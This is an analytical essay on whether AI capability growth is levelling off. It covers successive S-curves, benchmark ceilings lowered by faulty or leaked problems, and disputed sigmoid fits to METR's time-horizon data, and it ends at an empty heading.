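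Later data do not suggest it either. *Statistical Framework* finds a rising trend in North America's cumulative share of the science and economics prizes, in data up to 2022. Modis's own later model, fitted to data from 1901 to 2009, treats the United States and all other countries as two competitors. Each would win about half of all future prizes, so the cumulative American count would have no ceiling.

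### The airspeed record

Some plateaus do last. Astral Codex Ten describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, starting with propellers. Each generation improved until it approached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last reached about 3,500 km/h, a record nobody has beaten since.

The essay is not quite right to call the last generation ramjets. The Lockheed SR-71 holds the record, set in July 1976 at about 3,530 km/h. Its engines were turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed, when some of the incoming air bypassed the core and went straight to the afterburner.

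This ceiling is only partly physical. The X-15, a rocket plane, had flown about twice as fast in 1967, but a bomber carried it into the air, so it does not compete for the same record. The essay also cites a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything faster. The ceiling is thus the speed beyond which further gains were not worth the cost, and it could rise if somebody had a strong reason to pay for them. After fifty years, saturation under present conditions is still by far the best explanation for the plateau.

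A shorter plateau would have been weak evidence, because performance often rises in steps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, cite a 2005 study by Sood and Tellis of 14 technologies from four markets, in which performance looked more like a series of steps separated by long flat periods than a single S-curve.

M'Hamdi and Jeong looked for the same pattern in about 1.74 million records of electronic components. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the running maximum of the yearly 99th percentile. They counted a rise of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance. Most episodes of substantial advance (77.8%) lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

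Some of this concentration follows from the method. Each window is chosen to begin with a large gain, so the first year would usually have the largest gain even if gains arrived at random. Using a running maximum also turns dips into flat stretches, which makes steady but noisy progress look more like jumps separated by plateaus. The share of one-year episodes depends on the threshold for a substantial advance, though not on the choice of windows. A capability that improved by 20% every year, for example, would have no substantial advances.

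They then tried to forecast the advances, using 204 capabilities and testing each forecast on later data. One set of models used only the history of the frontier. The other added twenty indicators, including measures of the mix of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers, but these did not improve the forecasts. If this holds elsewhere, forecasters cannot expect ordinary catalogue data to show when a flat stretch in performance will end.

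### How successive S-curves add up to exponential growth

Each technology in a sequence can saturate while the total keeps growing exponentially. Let every new curve start a time T after the previous one and have a ceiling c times as high:

S(t) = Σ cⁱK / (1 + e^(−r(t − iT)))

Here i numbers the curves. If the sequence continues indefinitely in both directions, each curve at time t + T is c times the previous curve at time t, so S(t + T) = cS(t). The total therefore grows at an average rate of ln(c)/T, even though every curve levels off. The sum is finite only if r is greater than ln(c)/T, so each new curve must at first grow faster than the total.

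Hirooka's example is the integrated circuit. The number of devices on a chip quadrupled every three to four years, and each grade of chip had its own shorter cycle of development and sales. If each generation multiplies the number of devices by c = 4 and a new one arrives every T = 3.5 years, the number doubles every 1.75 years on average. How smooth this growth looks depends on how long each generation takes to climb its own S-curve.

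| Time for one generation to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling | Fastest doubling time of the total | Slowest doubling time of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.75 years | 10 months | 7.7 years |

The long-run trend is the same in both cases. In the first, the generations overlap so much that a few measurement errors would hide the transitions between them. In the second, growth nearly stops between generations, so a forecaster could find a convincing plateau every three and a half years.

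Modis suggests that the best time for a change is when the new process has completed 3% of its growth and the old one about 90%. With curves of equal height, this spacing makes absolute growth fall to about 40% of its peak halfway between the midpoints of successive curves. So even a succession that Modis would call harmonious includes regular and quite deep slowdowns.

Successive S-curves add up to exponential growth only if each is larger than the one before by a constant factor. If each adds the same amount, the total grows linearly. If technologies instead multiply each other's effects, as in a model of AI progress that multiplies sigmoids, improvements by the same factor are enough, because their logarithms add. In either case, growth ends when no new technology takes over, as happened with the airspeed record.

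A successor is hard to detect early from the total. In the chip example, suppose the existing generations have all saturated and the next has reached 1% of its ceiling. The successor then makes up only about 3% of the total, which is less than many measurement errors. But if it takes 3.5 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, it will match the newest of the old generations in under three years.

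## When an AI benchmark score flattens, what has reached its limit?

Gains in a benchmark score have to slow near 100%, even if models keep improving at a constant rate, because few unsolved problems remain. The score can also level off below 100% because some of the problems are faulty, in which case better models would not raise it. A flat score is therefore weak evidence about whether models have stopped improving until someone has examined the unsolved problems.

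### Steady progress on a percentage scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's abilities from their test answers. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

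score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Now suppose that ability rises by a constant amount g each year and reaches D at time tₘ. Then C − D = g(t − tₘ), and the score becomes

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−αg(t − tₘ)))

This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate of r = αg. Ability rises linearly throughout, and the S-shape comes entirely from converting ability into a percentage.

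Ho and colleagues estimated the ability of the best models without assuming any trend over time, and found that it rose by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that pace, the top score on a benchmark with α = 1 takes 8 years to rise from 10% to 90%, and the top score on one with α = 5 takes 1.6 years.

The logit transform reverses the conversion. The logit of the score is α(C − D), so equal steps in ability are equal steps in logits. A rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75 logits, the same as a rise from 50% to 68%. The progress is easier to see in the share of problems the model fails, which roughly halves with each step of this size, from 10% to 5%, 2.4% and 1.2%.

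The transform also magnifies the effect of luck near the ceiling. On a test of 100 problems, one extra correct answer adds 0.04 logits at 50% but 0.70 logits at 98%. Scores very close to the ceiling are therefore weak evidence of how fast ability is rising, on either scale.

### How the spread of difficulty shapes the curve

Suppose a model solves every problem whose difficulty is below its ability and fails all the others. Its score is then the share of problems below its ability, so a graph of score against ability shows how the difficulties are distributed. If the difficulties form a bell-shaped cluster, the score climbs fastest as ability passes through the middle of the cluster.

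One such bell curve, the logistic distribution, gives exactly the formula above, with α = 1.8/s, where s is the standard deviation of the difficulties. Doubling s halves the slope and doubles the time the score takes to climb. In practice, models solve some problems on one attempt and fail them on the next, which reduces the slope further.

The next table shows three imaginary benchmarks as ability rises steadily by 0.55 units a year. Each row is 11 months after the one before. The first two benchmarks have a difficulty of 2.25, but one has a narrow spread (α = 6) and the other a wide one (α = 2). In the third, 70% of the problems cluster around a difficulty of 1.5 and 30% around 3, and both clusters have α = 6.

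| Ability | Narrow spread | Wide spread | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 18% | 35% |
| 2.0 | 18% | 38% | 67% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 62% | 71% |
| 3.0 | 99% | 82% | 85% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 92% | 99% |

The score on the narrow benchmark jumps from 18% to 82% in 11 months, which looks like a breakthrough. The score on the benchmark with two clusters rises only 4 points over the same period. This plateau is temporary and ends without any change in how fast the models improve, but a forecaster could reasonably put the ceiling just above 70% during it.

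If the problems are spread evenly from easiest to hardest, the score rises in a straight line and stops abruptly at 100%. Ho and colleagues also tried this shape, which explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. The two did about equally well in cross-validation. The S-curve is therefore more a convenient assumption than a finding, and a score can reach its ceiling with little slowdown beforehand.

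Describing each model by one number is also a simplification. Claude models score higher than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. So scores on one benchmark could flatten because developers are concentrating on other skills.

### Faulty problems lower the ceiling

The formula so far assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, however, guessing alone gives 25%, and errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%. With b for the score from guessing and u for the highest attainable score, the formula becomes

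score = b + (u − b) / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

On SWE-bench Verified, u is far below 100%. The benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 problems for faults, but many faults remained.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In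 another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model can solve them and the rest are sound, the highest possible score is 83.6%. In the six months before the audit, the record rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, which OpenAI described as a slowdown. That is a gain of 0.35 logits if the ceiling is 100%, but 1.25 logits if it is 83.6%. With the lower ceiling, the best model already solves about 97% of the solvable problems.

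This calculation is rough, because near a ceiling a small error in the ceiling's estimated height greatly changes the result. The other 362 problems may also contain faults, though probably fewer that make them unsolvable, since o3 solved them consistently. Still, the calculation shows that the same six months can look like stagnation or rapid progress, depending on where one puts the ceiling.

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath has had similar trouble. Its original problems typically take a specialist several hours, and those in its hardest tier, Tier 4, are research-level. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes a 12 June update that corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

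The next table shows each benchmark's maximum possible score if all its faulty problems were unsolvable. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of Pro's public problems too.

| Benchmark | Problems | Faulty | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | at least 82 | 84% |
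| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | about 220 | 70% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, before correction | 300 | 128 | 57% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, before correction | 50 | 19 | 62% |

These are rough estimates, since some of the errors may have been mild enough to leave a problem solvable. If the FrontierMath figures are about right, a model that could solve every sound problem in Tier 4 would have levelled off at 62%. Without the correction, forecasters might have mistaken that plateau for a limit on what AI can do in mathematics.

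Correcting a benchmark also makes it harder to compare scores from before and after the correction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro set a record by solving 15 of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 31%. By June, the record on the corrected version was 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. If the highest possible score on the original version was 62%, GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved half of the sound problems, so up to 19 of the 57 percentage points between the two records may come from the correction.

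AI models saturated the corrected Tier 4 within three months. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining problem in September and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. AI models have now solved every problem at least once, which suggests that the corrected ceiling is close to 100%.

### Leaked problems can lift scores above the ceiling

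A faulty problem is unsolvable only for a model that has to rely on its description. A model that has seen the accepted solution during training can reproduce the detail that the tests demand. If a share e of the problems is faulty, and the model knows the accepted solution to a share c of those, the ceiling rises from 1 − e to

u = 1 − e + ec

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82 faulty problems, c is 38% and the ceiling rises by 6.2 percentage points, from 83.6% to 89.8%. That is slightly more than the record had gained in six months. The gain was not necessarily due to leaks, because many of the same solutions may also have leaked to earlier models.

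In one case, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that this detail came from information about the web framework Django, which had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. A human expert could also know this from public software history, without having seen the benchmark.

Other evidence points more directly to the benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, for up to 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. Each model reproduced parts of the official solution or the exact problem text for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed details, so OpenAI used a second model to check for this. OpenAI published examples but didn't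 report how often this recall occurred, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Leaks also raise scores on sound problems, but by less as models improve. If a model would solve a share p of the sound problems unaided and has memorised a share m of them, it solves p + m(1 − p). With m at 50%, memorising adds 25 points to a score of 50% but only 1.5 points to a score of 97%. Near the ceiling, leaks can add points mainly through faulty problems, which supports OpenAI's view that further gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark.

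Keeping problems private reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. That access cannot explain the record of 88% in June, because Claude Fable 5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, set it.

### Fitting curves to a single benchmark

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the record scores on five benchmarks up to December 2025. Each series had only 7 to 10 points, and the logistic and Gompertz curves each had four adjustable parameters, including the ceiling.

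Krakauer chose between them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a curve fits and adds a penalty of 2 for each adjustable number, so lower is better. In the table, MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, MATH tests competition mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science.

| Benchmark | Points | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line | Ceiling of the best fit |
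|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

For MMLU, the three AIC values are too close to identify a best model. A difference of Δ in AIC corresponds to a relative likelihood of e^(−Δ/2), which makes the straight line 58% as plausible as the logistic. For MATH, the straight line is clearly the best of the three by AIC, but it cannot hold for long because it would soon pass 100%. The fitted ceiling for HumanEval is also impossible because it is above 100%.

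Only GPQA Diamond seems to give strong evidence for an S-curve, with an AIC 13 lower for the logistic than for the straight line. But AIC penalizes complicated curves too little when there are few points. The standard correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), where n is the number of points and k is the number of fitted parameters, including the size of the errors. With eight points, this adds 30 to the logistic and 6 to the straight line. The corrected values are 46.7 for the logistic and 35.6 for the straight line, which favours the straight line because lower values are better.

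The fitted ceiling of 92% for GPQA Diamond has also turned out to be too low, as OpenAI reported a score of 96% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The logistic and Gompertz curves had nearly identical AIC values, so the choice between them was almost arbitrary, even though it has a large effect on the fitted ceiling.

Krakauer describes these results as provisional because there are so few data. The fits also use running maxima, which rise partly through luck. It would be better to set the ceiling independently of the scores. If an audit shows that 5% of the problems are faulty, a forecaster can fix the ceiling at 95% and use the scores to estimate only the slope and the midpoint.

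### How many benchmarks are saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey so far, examines 60 text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and are close to the benchmark's apparent ceiling, and stagnated when the scores fail to separate the models but are not near the ceiling. By the paper's measure, 29 of the 60 show high or very high saturation.

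Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the expected sampling error:

S = exp(−(s₁ − s₅)²/SE²), where SE² = [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/√n

Here n is the number of problems. An index near 1 means the gap could easily be due to chance. For a benchmark with 400 problems and scores of 92% and 90%, the index is 0.95, which counts as very high saturation.

However, the index does not measure the distance to the ceiling, because it uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. Scores of 20% and 18% on the same benchmark give an index of 0.97, although 80% of the problems remain unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low, and that the scores of better models may later diverge again. The count of 29 therefore includes both benchmarks with no problems left to solve and benchmarks on which the leading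 models happen to have similar scores.

The count also depends on the formula's use of the square root of n. Sampling theory would use n itself, but Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating. Using n lowers the index in the first example from 0.95 to 0.38, which is in the moderate category. When they made this change across all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category. The ranking was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.92, so the survey is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

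Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives more weight to the same gap between scores when a benchmark is larger. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but only four were private.

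Benchmarks written by experts tended to last longer, and Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as one example. Scores on it had been flat for years, but near the bottom of the scale.

### The end of ARC-AGI's flat stretch

ARC-AGI, which François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. The solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of one grid turning into another, then apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%.

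The ability estimates by Ho and colleagues suggest that much of the flat stretch in general-purpose language models' ARC-AGI scores came from the benchmark's scale. They put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4o at 1.76 and o3 at 2.48. The 0.75-unit increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4o raised the ARC-AGI score by 5 points, while the slightly smaller increase from GPT-4o to o3 raised it by about 71. A forecaster looking at general-purpose models in mid-2024, before that second increase, could have concluded that they were incapable of the reasoning the puzzles require. Programs built specially for the puzzles did better, passing 50% that year.

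A single S-curve can produce both results. For the score to rise from 5% to 76% over 0.72 units of ability, α has to be about 5.7. The same curve gives GPT-3 a score of less than 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is only a rough check, because the ability estimate is for the version of o3 that OpenAI released in 2025, not the preview, and ARC-AGI is one of the benchmarks used to estimate ability. Ability also rose faster towards the end, since the first step took about four years and the second less than one.

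Low scores can mislead forecasters about new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because nearly all the scores so far lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, uses small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score at the March release was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reports a score of 62.7% in early September.

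The rate of progress seems to have more than tripled in percentage points, from about 7 a month before July to about 24 a month afterwards, but it hardly changed in logits, going from 1.1 a month to 1.0. Three scores cannot establish a trend, and the first is so low that a small error in it would change its logit a lot. Still, the scores give little reason to think that the models suddenly began to improve faster in July.

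The harness, the software through which a model takes the test, can also lower scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, which discards the model's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own setup, which keeps the reasoning and summarises older material. The difference is 2 logits, or about two months of progress at the rate the record score has been rising.

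## Is the length of tasks that AI can do levelling off?

METR's measurements show no levelling off up to the spring of 2026. By then the best models had reached the longest tasks on which METR can measure them reliably, so later measurements cannot show whether growth has levelled off since. In February 2026, however, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to the same measurements and concluded that growth had passed its inflection point in June 2025. Their conclusion was disputed, and better models appeared within weeks, which makes this a good test of how far to trust a ceiling estimated by fitting a curve.

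### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. The 66 shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours, and the remaining seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

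Skilled people attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The time horizon h is the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, β is ln(4)/ln(5), or about 0.86. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon then solves 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

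This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. It describes one model at one time, so it doesn't show whether the horizons of successive models follow an S-curve.

METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which amounts to fitting an exponential to the horizons. The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days) from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3 in 2025, with 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single horizon, because easy tasks in the suite would raise every model's horizon and so shift the line without changing its slope.

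In a later note on the limits of time horizons (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors warned that many people overstate how precise the measure is. He added that people often misread a time horizon as the length of time an AI can work independently.

Kwa and colleagues also tried straight-line and hyperbolic growth, but both fitted badly. They did not fit a logistic curve, because its early part looks much like an exponential, and without signs of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". Such early data therefore cannot show that there is a ceiling or rule one out.

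### An inflection in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted the logistic curve anyway. They used METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their curve has three adjustable numbers:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the growth rate and the midpoint. The fit minimises the squared errors in minutes and puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before publication.

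They present this as a rebuttal of METR, which they say claimed that a sigmoid fit puts the inflection point far in the future. The appendix they cite claims only that nobody can date a plateau from these data, which is weaker and harder to refute.

Ge and colleagues date the inflection to the day, but they give no margin of error and no ceiling. Fitting their curve to METR's published horizons for the same 15 models gives a ceiling of about 3.5 hours, with an average squared error that matches theirs. When they published, the fitted curve had already reached about 3 hours, half an hour below that ceiling.

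### Errors in minutes

The average squared error is 27.37 for the sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential, which means a typical miss of 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair, because they chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR chose its line to minimise errors in the logarithm. The sigmoid also has an extra adjustable number, and both scores come from the data used to fit the curves.

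How much the scale matters becomes clear when one sets both curves beside the measurements.

| Model | Release | METR's horizon | Sigmoid | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 0.0001 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 19 seconds | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 39 minutes | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | 131 minutes | 90 minutes |
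| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 162 minutes | 166 minutes | 129 minutes |

The sigmoid's estimate for GPT-2 is wrong by a factor of more than ten thousand, but that is only about 0.03 minutes, so it adds almost nothing to the total error in minutes. More than 90% of the exponential's error comes from the four newest models, all of which lie above its curve. The exponential scores badly because it is too low for these models, which is an odd reason to prefer a curve with a nearby ceiling.

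Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid by squared errors in minutes. Fitting an exponential the same way improves its score from 340 to about 90, so most of the gap between the two curves' scores comes from the choice of scale. The rest of the gap is real when horizons are measured in minutes, because the last few rise in nearly a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, the points bend slightly upwards, so the best logistic fit to the same 15 models has no ceiling.

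### Base ability times reasoning

Ge and colleagues don't rest their case on the simple sigmoid. They think that two technologies produced the growth. One is the base model, which improved as developers trained larger models on more data. The other is reasoning, the training of models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In their model the two multiply:

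h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ r(d))

Both b and r are sigmoids in the release date d, and r applies only to models with reasoning. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning began to drive it just as improvement in base models was slowing, and that growth will end unless something else replaces reasoning as its source.

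Ge and colleagues compared this version with one in which b and r are exponentials. The squared errors were 204 for the sigmoids and 2,875 for the exponentials, which they take as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible. But these errors are weak evidence about which kind of growth is more likely, because neither version was fitted to minimize them. Ge and colleagues fitted both to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, and only afterwards computed errors in minutes. If they had minimized those errors instead, the exponential version would have fitted no worse than METR's own curve, which has an error of 340, because it reduces to that curve when γ₂ is close to zero.

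Their theorem concerns a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced midpoints:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and α ≥ 2

Here x is time and α is the interval between midpoints. They prove that f grows like e^(kx) before time zero, then ever more slowly, and that from the last midpoint onwards it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. Well before its midpoint, each factor is almost an exponential with a growth rate of 1, so the product of k factors grows at a rate of about k. Each time x passes a midpoint, one factor stops growing and the total rate falls by about 1. With three factors and α = 2, the growth rate starts close to 3 and falls to 2.4 at the first midpoint, 1.5 at the second and 0.6 at the third.

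The theorem is correct, but it describes a different process from the one in their account. Every factor in the theorem's product grows from the beginning, so on a logarithmic axis the product bends downwards throughout, and no new technology restores the old pace. In their fitted model, however, the reasoning factor, 1 + γ₂r, stays at 1 until reasoning arrives, then rises and levels off at 1 + γ₂. A chain of such factors can keep growth roughly exponential for as long as new ones arrive. The date of the plateau then depends on how many technologies are still to come, and neither the theorem nor the data contain that number.

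Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau is "baked into" their model unless there are further breakthroughs, and say that whether to expect one is a question for people who know the field. Kwa and colleagues at METR had already suggested that training models to act as agents might be a one-time boost, after which horizons would grow more slowly, though they thought faster growth more likely.

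### What the next models did

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had already passed the sigmoid's ceiling by the time the curve was published. It was not among the 15 models, and METR first estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes.

Much larger gains followed. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same week as the paper, at about 12 hours, at least three times the fitted ceiling. It estimated that of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more, at least four times the ceiling.

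The comparison needs adjusting because METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, and some horizons rose. GPT-5's horizon went from 137 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. If the ceiling rises by the same proportion, it becomes about 5.5 hours, which is still less than half of the 12-hour horizon. METR (2026) later checked its modelling assumptions and made a correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, but a reduction of that size would still leave the 12-hour horizon well above the ceiling.

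One can also test for the inflection without assuming a ceiling, using only the newer suite. After an inflection point, the record should rise by fewer minutes per day than before. It rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 214 with GPT-5 in August, or by 0.9 minutes a day. It then rose by 1.0 minutes a day from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, and by about 5.5 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. That last rise was the fastest so far in minutes per day, and it came eight months after growth supposedly peaked.

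METR's long-run exponential did no better than the sigmoid. The table below gives forecasts for February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The first two come from fits to the 15 models, with the results raised by 56% to allow for the new suite. The other two start from GPT-5's 214 minutes and apply the doubling times that METR calculated in January, before Opus 4.6 existed.

| Curve | Forecast for February 2026 |
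|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ceiling of 3.5 hours on the old suite | 4.8 hours |
| Exponential since 2019, doubling every 201 days | 4.4 hours |
| Exponential since 2023, doubling every 131 days | 9.3 hours |
| Exponential since 2024, doubling every 89 days | 14.7 hours |

So the claim that the horizon passed its inflection in June 2025 is wrong, and so is the ceiling implied by the fit. The more elaborate model's projections were also too low. Ge and colleagues say they stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and that exponential was already far too low in February. These results don't settle whether reasoning will saturate.

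Their broader point has held up better. They said they wanted to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts, not to make a rigorous forecast. The forecast based on METR's seven-month doubling time did turn out to be fragile, but it was too low. Extrapolating the faster trend seen since 2024 would have worked well, but in early 2025 Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from that period and put little confidence in that trend.

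*Position*, the version accepted for the ICML conference in 2026, makes the same claims, but its subtitle now asserts that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, where the earlier subtitle posed this as a question. Its abstract still says that the inflection point has already passed. The paper also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. One way is to publish the ceiling along with the inflection date. Given a ceiling of 3.5 hours, readers would have known which result would refute the forecast.

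### Can METR's data separate the curves?

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, fitted four shapes for the growth of ability over time to the data from the newer suite: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. Ability is on the scale of the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. The quadratic and the power law can both speed up.

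All four fitted about equally well. The forecasts had little in common.

| Growth of ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

These are average dates for a 50% chance of success, and a month means about 167 working hours. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019 and that he expected some of the shapes to fit the earlier years badly. When the analyst refitted all four shapes to the full record, the differences between them became smaller.

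A weakness in the test helps explain the tie. The test scores each curve by how well it predicts a single observation when fitted to all the others. This checks whether a curve can fill small gaps in past data, so curves that differ only in the future will always do about equally well. Separating them would require predicting all the later models from the earlier ones, as in the table for February 2026, and waiting for the curves to diverge.

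The reanalysis contains some evidence against slower-than-exponential growth. The power law can describe growth either slower or faster than exponential, and faster growth fitted the data better. But this excludes only a gradual slowdown that had already begun, so growth could still reach a ceiling later.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated this relationship from the data instead, and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicts results on held-out tasks better than the method they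 compare it with.

An uneven scale can by itself make progress appear to slow. If models improve at a constant rate in terms of difficulty, their horizons will grow quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then more slowly. On the older suite, the horizon doubled about every 100 days between GPT-4o in May 2024 (9 minutes) and o1 in December (39 minutes), then about every 170 days over the next year. The inflection that Ge and colleagues found, in June 2025, falls within that slower period, and moving past the 2-to-30-minute range may account for part of the change. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they add that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons.

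### The case for expecting the trend to continue

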